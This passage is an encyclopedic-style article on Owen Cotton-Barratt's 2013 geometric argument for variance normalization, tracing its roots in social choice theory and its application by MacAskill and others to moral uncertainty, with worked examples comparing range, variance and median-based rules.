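# Owen Cotton-Barratt's geometric argument for variance normalization in preference aggregation

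## The missing common scale and early rules for supplying one, up to 2013

Variance normalization puts different people's preferences on a common scale before adding them together. It rescales the numbers that represent each person's preferences so that their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the same for everyone. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a geometric argument for the rule in a 24-page note of 2013, "Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences". The note belongs to social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. Moral philosophy has a formally similar problem, in which a person who is unsure about ethics has to combine the verdicts of rival moral theories. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, applied the argument to this problem, and Cotton-Barratt,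 MacAskill and Ord (2020) later developed it in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Both problems and the rival rule to variance normalization are older than the note.

### Utility functions and their arbitrary scale

A utility function assigns numbers to options to represent one person's preferences, including how strong they are relative to one another. The usual method for finding these numbers comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and uses lotteries. Suppose Ann likes coffee best, then tea, then water. There will be some chance of getting coffee, with water otherwise, that she finds exactly as good as getting tea for certain. If that chance is 70 percent, tea lies seven tenths of the way from water to coffee, and the numbers 0 for water, 7 for tea and 10 for coffee represent her preferences.

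The utilities 5 for water, 19 for tea and 25 for coffee also represent Ann's preferences. Multiplying her numbers by a positive constant a and adding a constant b, which replaces u(x) with a·u(x) + b, does not change the preferences they represent. This is called a positive affine transformation. Like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, it can change the zero and the unit but preserves the ratio of one gap to another. Ann's step from water to tea is 7/3 the size of her step from tea to coffee on either set of numbers. Because the unit of each person's utility function is arbitrary, the two functions cannot determine whether Ann's step from tea to coffee is larger than her friend Ben's step from beer to vodka.

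Economists also dispute whether these numbers measure strength of preference. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain this doubt, which they trace to the economist Amartya Sen. If someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a sure $500, the gap in von Neumann-Morgenstern numbers must be larger between $500 and $1,000 than between nothing and $500. That larger gap may reflect a taste for gambling rather than how much the second $500 would please them. Mongin and Pivato reply that additional axioms can make the numbers measure strength of preference. Writers on normalization generally assume that the numbers do measure it and address the difficulty that remains.

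The difficulty appears as soon as anyone tries to add. Let Ann and Ben choose between seeing a film and going for a walk.

| | Film | Walk |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | **4** | 3 |
| Ben, multiplied by ten | 10 | 20 |
| New sum | 13 | **21** |

Both of Ben's rows represent the same preferences, yet the first sum favors the film and the second favors the walk. Adding a constant to his numbers wouldn't change which option wins, since it raises both totals equally. Changing the multiplier can, and his preferences don't determine which multiplier to use.

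The economist John Harsanyi came close to showing that adding is nonetheless the right thing to do. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a social welfare function that is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem assumes that each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and that the group's preferences do too. It also assumes a Pareto condition: where everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and where some people prefer the first and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first. It follows that for any lottery p

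W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where W is the group's utility function, each U is an individual's, and the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive.

Harsanyi's conditions do not fix the weights, so a group can satisfy all of them while consistently counting Ann a thousand times as heavily as Ben. Requiring equal weights does not help, because dividing Ben's utility function by ten and multiplying his weight by ten leaves the group's ranking unchanged. "Equal weights" therefore has no content until somebody chooses which of Ben's many utility functions to use. Harsanyi later proposed choosing the functions so that the weights come out equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this choice.

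### Range normalization

A normalization is a rule that makes this choice: it picks one function to represent each person, so that all the functions lie on a common scale. The standard one sets everybody's worst option at 0 and best option at 1:

u\*(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u).

Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction alike, and an added constant cancels out, so u\* is the same whichever of his utility functions one starts from. Economists call this the zero-one rule. It is also called range normalization, because it equalizes the range, the gap between best and worst. The rule leaves out anyone who is indifferent between all the options, since their range is zero, but this does no harm because they have no stake in the choice. For the film and the walk, the rule gives Ann utilities of 1 and 0 and Ben 0 and 1, so the two options tie.

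With only two options, equalizing the range, the variance or the distance from the mean to the maximum gives the same result, because each depends only on the gap between the two options. These rules can give different results only when there are at least three options.

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen wrote that some people might think the zero-one rule fair between persons, but that other systems are just as symmetric. For example, one could assign 0 to each person's worst option and scale the rest so that the person's utilities sum to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that when everyone faces the same number of options, this equalizes the distance between each person's mean and minimum utility. The choice between the two rules matters, as adding a game of cards to Ann and Ben's options shows. Ann finds cards no better than the walk, and Ben likes cards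 nearly as much as the walk.

| | Film | Walk | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, zero-one rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, zero-one rule | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sum | **1** | **1** | 0.9 |
| Ann, Sen's alternative | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, Sen's alternative | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Sum | **1** | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The film now wins easily instead of tying, because Ben has to spread his one unit of utility over the two options he likes, while Ann puts all of hers on one. Both rules apply the same formula to Ann and Ben, so symmetry alone cannot be used to choose between the rules.

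The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences between people, but that it is unfair. He concluded that well-being cannot consist in the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, rejects his argument that the rule is the only way, as do Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. The table above shows why, at least if a comparison only has to be well defined and need not be correct.

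Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, gave a much better reason to prefer the zero-one rule. They proved that normalizing everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and summing them is the only procedure that satisfies a certain set of axioms for combining preferences over lotteries. They obtained the axioms by weakening those of Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem of 1951 had shown that there is no acceptable way to combine rankings alone. The most problematic of Arrow's axioms is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which makes the group's ranking of some options depend only on how individuals rank those same options. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, illustrates the problem. Two people have opposite favorites, each worth 1 to one of them and 0 to the other, and a third option is worth the same amount h to both. If h is close to 1,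 the third option looks like the best compromise, and if h is close to 0, it looks like the worst choice. Under Arrow's axiom, the group must rank the three options the same way in both cases, because the individual rankings have not changed.

Dhillon and Mertens therefore kept only a weaker requirement, the independence of redundant alternatives. An option is redundant if everybody finds it exactly as good as something else on offer, possibly a lottery. Changes in people's opinions of redundant options must not affect the group's ranking of the others. Suppose a play is added to the options, and Ann and Ben both find it exactly as good as the film in one case and exactly as good as cards in another. Their views of the film, the walk and the cards don't change. Under the zero-one rule, the film and the walk tie in both cases. Under Sen's alternative, the walk wins the first case by 0.53 to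 0.50, because Ann must now split her unit between the film and the play, and the film wins the second by 1 to 0.36.

So there was a principled answer to Sen, but it is only as convincing as the axiom. Variance normalization also violates the axiom, because the variance of a person's utilities depends on how many options lie at each level. Someone who thinks the options between the best and the worst should affect the scale will see the theorem as showing what is wrong with the axiom.

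Brandl's own theorem covers groups whose members also disagree about the facts. Its rule averages their probabilities and sums their zero-one utilities. A monotonicity axiom requires that when a group is indifferent between two actions, a newcomer's preference breaks the tie, provided the newcomer's different beliefs about the facts make no difference to those actions. This yields a weighted sum in which each person's weight depends only on that person's preferences. Independence of redundant actions then keeps each person's weight the same whatever their preferences, and anonymity, the requirement to treat everyone alike, makes all the weights equal. The theorem also assumes that a group of one has the preferences of its only member, that nobody can impose their beliefs on the rest, and that small changes in individual preferences never produce jumps in the group's.

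Karni and Weymark are more open about their starting point in a more recent defense, *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (2024). They add one axiom to Harsanyi's, that the group should be indifferent when two people want opposite things with equal strength and nobody else minds. Equal weights follow, but only because they measure strength of preference on the zero-one scale to begin with. They call this a normative judgment, and accept that it treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not.

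The purpose of the zero-one rule is therefore unclear. Brandl takes it to postulate that the gap between best and worst is equally intense for everyone, which is a claim about people. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, classes relative utilitarianism with the methods that make no comparisons between people and rely on procedural criteria. The same ambiguity returned when philosophers took up the rule for a different purpose.

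### Moral theories in place of people

People can be unsure what morality requires even when they know all the relevant facts. One response is to act on whichever theory seems likeliest. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* brings out the trouble with that: someone who gives 49 percent credence to the view that certain animals matter morally would inflict massive harm on them for a very slight human benefit. The main alternative is to weigh what is at stake on each theory. A choice-worthiness function is a moral theory's counterpart of a utility function, a set of numbers for how strong the reasons for each option are. Maximizing expected choice-worthiness means choosing the option A with the highest value of

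C(T₁)·CW₁(A) + C(T₂)·CW₂(A) + …,

where C(T) is one's credence in a theory and CW(A) is the choice-worthiness of A according to it.

This is Harsanyi's sum with credences as the weights, and it also lacks a common scale. Using it requires intertheoretic comparisons, which compare the size of a difference on one theory with the size of a difference on another. For example, the best population has the highest average well-being under average utilitarianism and the highest total well-being under total utilitarianism. Halving average well-being to quadruple the population is therefore wrong under the first theory and obligatory under the second. To weigh the two theories, one must know whether doing this is more wrong under the first than refusing is under the second. The philosophers James Hudson and Edward Gracely thought such questions never have answers, and John Broome thought they almost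 never do.

MacAskill works through a case, due to Toby Ord, in which intuition seems to offer a way out and then fails. Someone divides their credence equally between the two theories and must choose among three populations:

| | People | Well-being of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | N | 100 | 100N |
| B | 10N | 99 | 990N |
| C | 1,000N | 1 | 1,000N |

On each theory B is 99 percent as good as the best option, whatever the number N, so B looks like the obvious compromise. Let one point of average well-being be worth M points of total well-being. Then B beats C only if M is greater than about 0.1N, and beats A only if M is less than 890N. When N is 1, M must be below 890; when N is 10,000, M must be above 1,020. No single exchange rate delivers the compromise at both sizes. (MacAskill uses N = 1 and N = 1,000, but the thesis contains an arithmetical slip, and at those two sizes a rate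 of 500, say, would do.)

In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed what amounts to the zero-one rule for theories. Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories tells a decision-maker to treat the best available option as equally right on every theory, and the worst available option likewise, except where a theory is indifferent between all of them. This is range normalization within a single decision. An example from MacAskill shows it at work, again with equal credence in two theories:

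| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 2, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With the numbers as first written, C has the highest expected choice-worthiness, at 50 against 49.5 for B. C wins only because someone happened to write the second theory in a smaller unit, which makes its numbers larger. After rescaling, B, which both theories regard as nearly the best option, wins with 9 against 5 for each of the others.

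Lockhart expected critics to call the principle ad hoc, and defended it as a principle of fair competition, comparable to counting every qualified voter's ballot equally however strongly the voter feels. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006) that the principle treats theories equally even when much more is at stake according to one than according to another. Fairness is a weak reason for doing so if the aim is to find out how theories really compare, since a theory, unlike a voter, can hardly be treated unfairly. MacAskill accepts this point and keeps the principle only as a possible guide for cases where no true comparison exists.

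Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, added that the principle makes the ranking of two actions depend on which other actions are available, assigns inconsistent values, and can lead to a course of action that is worse than another. These faults arise largely because the principle rescales theories in every decision, and a wider version of the rule might avoid them. That version would still face Sepielli's fourth objection, that even if theories deserve equal treatment, Lockhart had given no reason to equalize the maximum and minimum rather than, for instance, the mean and the maximum.

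Sepielli's alternative gives a different result for Ann and Ben's choice among film, walk and cards. It sets the distance from mean to maximum at 1 for each of them, which makes the gap between film and walk 1.5 for Ann and 2.7 for Ben, so the walk wins. The zero-one rule gave a tie, and Sen's alternative chose the film.

MacAskill concluded that Sen and Sepielli were both right, and that nobody had given a principled reason for equalizing the range rather than another statistic. That is slightly too strong, because Dhillon and Mertens had given one for aggregating people's preferences. But their axioms concern how a group's ranking may respond when individual preferences change, whereas Lockhart had appealed to an equal share of influence over the decision. Nobody had yet defined that influence precisely enough to calculate which statistic, if any, equalizes it.

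## The 2013 note: distance from indifference and honest voting

*Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013) is about people's preferences, but MacAskill says that his conversations with Cotton-Barratt about moral uncertainty prompted its results. He adds that he had "very little input on the proofs". His thesis, dated February 2014, cites the note as a manuscript on an Oxford University web page and takes two arguments from it. One is based on measuring a person's influence by how far their utility function is from complete indifference. The other is based on how much a voter can expect to gain by voting.

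### Utility functions as points in space

A utility function is uniform if it gives every option the same utility. Adding a uniform function doesn't change which option gets the highest total. Multiplying any other function by a positive number less than one brings it closer to a uniform function and reduces its effect on the total. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest uniform function.

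We can measure the distance between utility functions by treating each function's list of utilities as coordinates. With two options, a function is a point in the plane, with the first option's utility as its horizontal coordinate and the second's as its vertical coordinate. With n options, it is a point in n-dimensional space. The uniform functions (0, 0, …, 0), (1, 1, …, 1) and so on form a straight line through the origin, which in the plane is the diagonal.

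Adding a constant to a function moves its point parallel to the uniform line, and multiplying by a positive number moves it directly toward or away from the origin. Together, these moves cover a half-plane whose edge is the uniform line, and every point in it represents the same preferences. Other preferences have other half-planes, which all meet at the uniform line like the pages of a book at its spine, and normalizing means choosing one point in each half-plane.

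To find how far a function u = (u₁, …, uₙ) lies from the line, first subtract its mean m from every coordinate:

u′ = (u₁ − m, …, uₙ − m).

This moves the point parallel to the line, so the distance stays the same. The coordinates of u′ add up to zero, and the points with that property form a hyperplane, a flat space with one dimension fewer than the whole, which passes through the origin at right angles to the uniform line. The nearest uniform function to u′ is therefore the origin, and by Pythagoras's theorem the distance is

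d = √[(u₁ − m)² + … + (uₙ − m)²].

Multiplying u′ by a positive number moves it along a ray from the origin and multiplies d by the same number. The normalized function is u′/d, the only point on the ray at distance 1 from the origin. Any other distance would work equally well, as long as it is the same for everyone.

The usual variance σ² is the average of the squared deviations from the mean, so d, the square root of their sum, is √n times the standard deviation σ. The 2020 paper defines variance as the sum, and its proof calls d the standard deviation. MacAskill's thesis defines variance as the average but also calls d the standard deviation. The discrepancy is harmless as long as n stays fixed, because √n is then the same for every function and equal distances mean equal variances. It matters when the number of options changes, since a function at distance 1 has a standard deviation of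 0.5 over four options but only 0.1 over a hundred.

### Two options and three

The 2020 paper illustrates the method with two options, A and B, and three choice-worthiness functions. The last two columns of this table show the result of subtracting the mean and dividing by the distance.

| | A | B | Distance | A, normalized | B, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | −4 | 1 | 5/√2 ≈ 3.54 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
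| T₂ | 3 | 4 | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| T₃ | 4 | 1 | 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

T₁ and T₂ become identical because they represent the same ranking. Multiplying T₂'s numbers by 5 and subtracting 19 gives T₁'s. With two options, the hyperplane perpendicular to the uniform line is a line with only two rays from the origin, one for preferring A and one for preferring B. Any normalization that treats the two options alike must put its two points equally far from the origin, so the rules agree here and the option with more credence behind it wins.

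With three options, the hyperplane is a plane, and variance and range normalization give different results. The functions with a given variance form a circle around the origin, while those with a given range form a regular hexagon. At the hexagon's corners, the middle option is as good as the best or as bad as the worst. Halfway along each side, it lies midway between the two. The corners are farther from the origin than the rest of the hexagon, so range normalization gives more influence, by this measure, to people who see every option as either best or worst.

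Ann and Ben's choice between a film, a walk and a game of cards shows the difference. Ann's zero-one utilities of 1, 0 and 0 put her at a corner, at a distance of 0.816. Ben's utilities of 0, 1 and 0.9 put him on a side, at 0.779. Moving both onto the circle stretches Ben's function a little more than Ann's:

| | Film | Walk | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.816 | −0.408 | −0.408 |
| Ben | −0.813 | 0.471 | 0.342 |
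| Sum | 0.003 | **0.063** | −0.066 |

The walk now narrowly beats the film, where the zero-one rule gave a tie.

The geometry is not a strong argument on its own, because it treats influence as straight-line distance, and other distance measures lead to other normalizations, such as range normalization. A circle has no corners and so favors no direction, but that is an aesthetic reason for preferring it. The voting argument gives a more practical reason.

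### Voting with a fixed variance

In fixed-variance voting, each voter scores every option, using any scores with a set variance, and the option with the highest total wins. Voters are free to misrepresent their preferences, but by Theorem 19 of the note, they do best by submitting their own utility functions. Theorem 14 already relies on this result.

The result holds for a voter who has little influence and no information about the other voters. It follows from two assumptions, which resemble those in the appendix of the 2020 paper. The first is that one vote matters only when two options are nearly tied for the lead, and that near-ties among three or more are rare enough to ignore. The second is that, as far as the voter knows, every pair of options is equally likely to be the pair in contention.

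Suppose that B is just ahead of A before Ann votes. Her scores v change the winner to A if v(A) − v(B) is larger than B's lead. For a small vote, the chance of this is proportional to v(A) − v(B), and if it happens she gains u(A) − u(B), where u is her true utility function. Her expected gain from this pair is therefore proportional to

[v(A) − v(B)] × [u(A) − u(B)].

If she scores B above A instead, she may swing the result from A to B. Both brackets then change sign, and the product stays the same. Adding up all the pairs, with her utilities measured from their mean, gives an expected gain of

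G = k(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ),

where k does not depend on how she votes.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the sum in brackets to at most the length of u times the length of v, where u and v are arrows from the origin. The sum reaches that limit only when the two arrows point the same way. Ann may as well give her scores a mean of zero, since adding the same amount to every option's score changes nothing. The fixed variance then determines the length of v, so she chooses only its direction. The best direction is that of u, so she should submit her true utilities, rescaled to the permitted variance.

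If the voting rule instead fixes the range, Ann can make v longer by pushing her scores toward the ends of the scale. Each term in G involves a single option, so she can consider the options one at a time. Her best vote gives the top score to every option she likes better than average and the bottom score to every option she likes less than average. In the three-option picture, this vote is always at a corner of the hexagon.

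Smith (2005), in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, had already derived this advice for range voting, in which voters score each candidate from 0 to 1 and the highest total wins. One of Smith's theorems assumes, much as above, that near-ties are rare and that a vote's chance of breaking one is proportional to the difference between its scores for the two candidates. A voter can then vote optimally using only scores of 0 and 1, which turns range voting into approval voting, where voters approve or disapprove of each candidate.

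To see how much exaggeration helps a voter, suppose Ann is one of many people choosing among five films, which she values at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The last column gives her expected gain, leaving out the constant k.

| Ann's vote | Worst | Fourth | Third | Second | Best | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Exaggerated, same range | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | **12** |
| Exaggerated, same variance | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 9.5 |

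Exaggerating raises her expected gain by a fifth when the range is fixed, but lowers it by about 5 percent when the variance is fixed. Under a fixed variance, she has to make her extreme scores less extreme in order to exaggerate the ones in the middle.

### When honesty stops paying

The first assumption, that each vote has little influence, fails in small groups. Smith describes an election with three candidates, whom the last voter values at 10, 5 and 0. The other votes add up to either 1, 1.1 and 1 or 0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the last voter doesn't know which. The honest scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 elect the first candidate in one case and the second in the other, and no vote made up only of zeros and ones does as well. In another of Smith's examples, the voter values the middle candidate at 0.832 and faces two opponents, one whose scores are known and one who votes at random. In 25 million simulated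 elections, giving that candidate 0.58 did better than giving the honest score or either extreme. So a fixed range does not always reward exaggeration, and even when it doesn't, the honest vote may not be the best one.

Fixed-variance voting can still reward lying. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on normalization with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, points out in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that this is true of any normalization that respects unanimous preferences and makes nobody a dictator. Armstrong credits Cotton-Barratt with showing that variance normalization resists strategic distortion when one utility function is reported without knowledge of the others, but admits to not fully understanding the point. The derivation above depends heavily on that ignorance. If Ann knows which options are in contention, some pairs matter more to her than others, and G no longer has its simple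 form.

Honest voting can still be the best strategy when voters have some knowledge of this kind. Suppose each option has a weight p that reflects how likely it is to be in contention, and that the chance of a near-tie between A and B is proportional to p(A) × p(B). Ann's expected gain is then proportional to the covariance of her scores and her utilities, computed with those weights. If the voting rule uses the same weights to compute the variance, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality applies as before, and she should still vote honestly. But the rule can use only one set of weights, so this works for everybody only if all the voters share the same beliefs about which options are likely to win, and real voters rarely do.

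Where their beliefs differ from the weights in the rule, the incentive to misreport can be large. Suppose the rule weights the five films equally, but Ann has seen a poll and is sure that only her second and fourth choices can win. She should then spend all of her variance on the gap between them:

| Ann's vote | Worst | Fourth | Third | Second | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
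| After the poll, fixed variance | 2 | −0.2 | 2 | 4.2 | 2 |
| After the poll, fixed range | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Under fixed variance, this more than doubles the gap between Ann's scores for the two frontrunners, from 2 to about 4.5, but she gives her favorite film the same score as the one she likes least. If everyone believes the poll and votes this way, one of the two frontrunners will win, even if nearly everyone likes a third film better than both. Under a fixed range, Ann also exaggerates the difference between the frontrunners, but she can still give her favorite the top score without shrinking that difference.

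Smith's work covers a class of rules under which voters choose their scores from a permitted set and the scores are added up. One of them, L2-sphere voting, fixes the sum of the squared scores. It is almost the same as fixed-variance voting, since a voter whose scores had a nonzero mean would waste part of the allowance on raising or lowering every option equally. Smith proved that, among the rules in this class that never give voters a reason to betray their favorite, range voting allows the most expression. For elections with polls, that is a good reason to fix the range and accept some exaggeration.

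Encouraging honest voting is not a good reason for variance normalization when the "voters" are moral theories. In defending the Borda rule, which uses only rankings, MacAskill dismisses the worry about tactical voting because theories are not agents and cannot conceal how they rank the options. A decision-maker who misreported a theory would only be deceiving herself. In this setting the formula for G is more useful than the advice to vote honestly, because it measures how much a theory's influence on the decision would improve the outcome by that theory's own standards.

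## Applying the argument to moral theories, 2014 to 2020

In his 2014 thesis, MacAskill turned this measure of influence into a rule for moral uncertainty called variance voting. It applies to theories that specify how much better one option is than another but have no common unit. The rule rescales their choice-worthiness functions to the same variance and then maximizes expected choice-worthiness. As the name suggests, it is a way to choose an option without determining how much is at stake on each theory, just as range voting does not assume that one voter's 10 stands for the same strength of feeling as another's.

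Variance normalization can also handle theories that only rank the options. Each option gets a Borda score, the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and these scores are scaled to the same variance as the other theories' scores. Theories that share a unit are scaled as a group with a single multiplier, because equalizing their variances separately would destroy the comparison between them.

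MacAskill chooses the variance to satisfy the principle of equal say, which requires theories held with equal credence to have equal influence on decisions. Matching average and total utilitarianism at a particular population size can violate this principle. Suppose one point of well-being counts the same on both theories in a world with one person. In a world of eight billion, giving everyone an extra point then counts as 1 on the average view and as eight billion on the total view. The total view therefore determines the answer to nearly every question about population, even for someone who finds the average view far more credible. If the theories are instead matched in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines nearly every decision.

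### What equal say is for

Sepielli objected to Lockhart that one cannot be unfair to a theory, and that more may be at stake according to one theory than according to another. The same objection applies to variance normalization. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* replies that whether the objection succeeds depends on the purpose of the normalization, and distinguishes three possible purposes.

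If the aim is to find out how theories truly compare, the objection is strong, and MacAskill adds to it. He imagines Meursault, who begins with common-sense ethics and then stops believing in the value of art, in duties to others, and finally in the value of his own happiness. It is natural to say that Meursault thinks less and less matters. But if all theories truly had equal variance, giving up on art would make everything else matter more, and the total would stay the same until the last step, when it would drop to nothing. The 2020 paper takes no position on this aim because its three authors disagree about whether giving theories equal say bears on how they truly compare.

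Another aim is to limit the influence of high-stakes theories, even where a true comparison exists. Suppose someone is 99.9999 percent sure of utilitarianism and puts the rest of her credence in a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both views value a life equally, she must refuse to lie even to save billions of people. Rescaling could prevent this, but she would be knowingly departing from her best estimate of what is at stake. The 2020 paper offers little defense of that departure beyond calling the alternative perverse.

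The thesis uses variance voting only for the remaining aim, which is to choose a scale where none exists. The objection fails here, because without a common scale it makes no sense to say that more is at stake on one theory than on another. But this doesn't show that influence should be exactly equal. The aim in the 2020 paper is a rule that does not generally recommend acts that are very bad according to a theory one is nearly certain of. Many scales would meet that condition, so long as they avoid extremes like those in the population example. Justifying exact equality requires a further appeal to neutrality between theories, which is only as clear as the measure of influence it relies on.

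### Two-level theories, outliers and Sophie

Before giving formal arguments, the thesis and the paper compare the rules on theories of different shapes. A bipolar theory puts almost every option at one of two levels, like the view that violating rights is wrong and everything else is permissible. An outlier theory rates most options about the same and a few as extremely good or extremely bad, as utilitarianism does if the limits on value are very high and very low. Range normalization depends only on a theory's highest and lowest values, so it shrinks the ordinary differences in an outlier theory to almost nothing and leaves the one big difference in a bipolar theory at full size.

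Sophie, for example, has 1 percent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 percent in a utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Under range normalization, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as replacing ten billion happy lives with ten billion lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. So Sophie must not lie, and this would hold even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001 percent. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call this incredible and reject range normalization because of it.

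The rules suggested by Sen and Sepielli fail a simpler test. Suppose one theory rates nine options at 0 and a tenth at −10, while its mirror image rates the same nine at 0 and the tenth at +10. The distance from mean to maximum is 1 for the first theory and 9 for its mirror image, so equalizing that distance makes the first theory's differences nine times as large as the second's. Equalizing the distance from minimum to mean does the reverse. Nothing about the two theories seems to justify either result.

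Variance normalization treats a theory and its mirror image alike, and gives a bipolar theory a smaller range than an outlier theory. Two other rules introduced in the 2020 paper do the same. One equalizes the mean absolute deviation from the median, the average distance between an option and the median option. The other equalizes the mean absolute difference, the average gap between two options. According to the paper, there is no clear intuition about which of the three rules handles these differently shaped theories best.

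Neither the thesis nor the paper works out what variance normalization implies for Sophie, and the answer may be unwelcome. Suppose that the lie would save three people, that a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, and that the absolutist theory forbids half of all options. That theory's standard deviation is then half the gap between forbidden and permitted options, so a lie is two standard deviations worse than a permitted option. At 1 percent credence in the ban, Sophie should lie only if the standard deviation of utilitarian value over all options is below about 150 lives. But if even one option in a billion reaches the ten-billion-life limits, that standard deviation is at least 316,000 lives. Sophie must then still give her family away, as she would at any credence above about 0.0005 percent.

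A rule that squares deviations is still very sensitive to rare extremes. The mean absolute deviation from the median does not square them, so the same rare options add only about ten lives to it. Under this measure, if the other options differ very little, Sophie may lie unless her credence in the ban exceeds 13 percent. These figures depend on invented weights, but they show that Sophie's case is not clearly evidence for variance normalization.

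### Other ways to measure distance

MacAskill says early in his chapter that only variance voting gives theories equal say, on either of two ways of making that idea precise. He is more cautious when he discusses distance. He allows that it could be measured by adding up the differences along each coordinate, as a taxi drives through a grid of streets. This measure leads to the median rule, which he says also gets the intuitive cases right. He therefore takes the geometry to narrow the choice to two rules, and relies on the argument from voting to choose between them. He also reports that the 2013 note considered and rejected a third distance, the largest single difference.

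By 2020 that third distance was back in contention. After an anonymous referee pressed the issue, the paper conceded that Euclidean distance is "not obviously correct" and set out a whole family of alternatives. For any number p of at least 1, the distance from a function u to the uniform function that gives every option the value a is

(|u₁ − a|ᵖ + … + |uₙ − a|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Choosing a to minimize this gives the distance to the nearest uniform function. When p is 1, the distance is called ℓ1, the best a is the median, and setting distances equal equalizes the mean absolute deviation from the median. When p is 2, the distance is Euclidean, the best a is the mean, and setting distances equal gives variance normalization. As p grows without limit, only the largest difference counts, which gives the ℓ∞ distance. The best a is then halfway between the highest and lowest values, so the distance is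 half the range.

An example with six options shows how much p matters. Theory K is bipolar and assigns them the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Theory L has two outliers and assigns them 10, 6, 5, 5, 4, 0. The decision-maker must choose between the second option, which L prefers by 6 to 4, and the fifth, which K prefers by 1 to 0.

| Distance | From K to uniform | From L to uniform | K's preference prevails above |
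|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (range) | 0.5 | 5 | 16.7% credence in K |
| Euclidean (variance) | 1.22 | 7.21 | 25.4% |
| ℓ1 (deviation from median) | 3 | 12 | 33.3% |

The last column comes from dividing each theory's preference by its distance. Under ℓ∞, K's preference becomes 1/0.5 = 2 and L's becomes 2/5 = 0.4, so K's prevails once credence in K exceeds 0.4/2.4, or about 17 percent. Someone with 20 percent credence in K should choose the fifth option under range normalization and the second under the other two rules. At 30 percent, variance normalization also favors the fifth. As p increases, L's two outliers contribute more to its distance, which goes from 4 times K's under ℓ1 to 10 times K's under ℓ∞. L's preference between the second and fifth options therefore loses influence relative to K's.

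The paper defends p = 2 by noting that Euclidean distance is the only one in the family that treats all directions alike, so that rotating the space changes no distances. But fairness between options requires only that relabeling them make no difference, which is true of every distance in the family. A rotation can also turn a bipolar theory into one with outliers, and assuming that this leaves the theory's influence unchanged presupposes what the argument is meant to prove.

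Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015), in *Geometry on the Utility Space*, offer a better reason for treating preferences as points on a sphere. They wanted a neutral way to generate random voters, and imposed two conditions on the distance between one person's preferences and another's. First, if Ann's preferences gradually change to match Ben's along the shortest path, she should keep every preference between lotteries that they shared at the start. Second, relabeling the options should leave all distances unchanged. With four or more options, only distance along the surface of a sphere meets both conditions, apart from the choice of unit. With three options, distance along the edges of the range-normalized hexagon also meets both.

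The theorem derives the sphere from conditions about agreement, which have more to do with preferences than rotations do. But it covers only Riemannian metrics, which measure very small steps by a version of Pythagoras's theorem, so it leaves out the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances. It also excludes complete indifference from the space, whereas the argument for variance normalization measures influence by the distance from indifference. Durand and colleagues stress that their theorem has "no message for interpersonal comparison of utilities". One could use their sphere to measure how much Ann and Ben disagree and still use range normalization to decide how much each counts.

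### Equal chances and equal gains

The voting argument starts from voting power, the chance that a vote decides an election when all the ways that other people could vote are equally likely. The 2020 paper adapts this to theories by imagining a decision-maker whose credences are unknown and who moves a tiny amount of credence, p, to a theory T. If S(A) was the expected choice-worthiness of option A before the change, it is now

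(1 − p)·S(A) + p·T(A).

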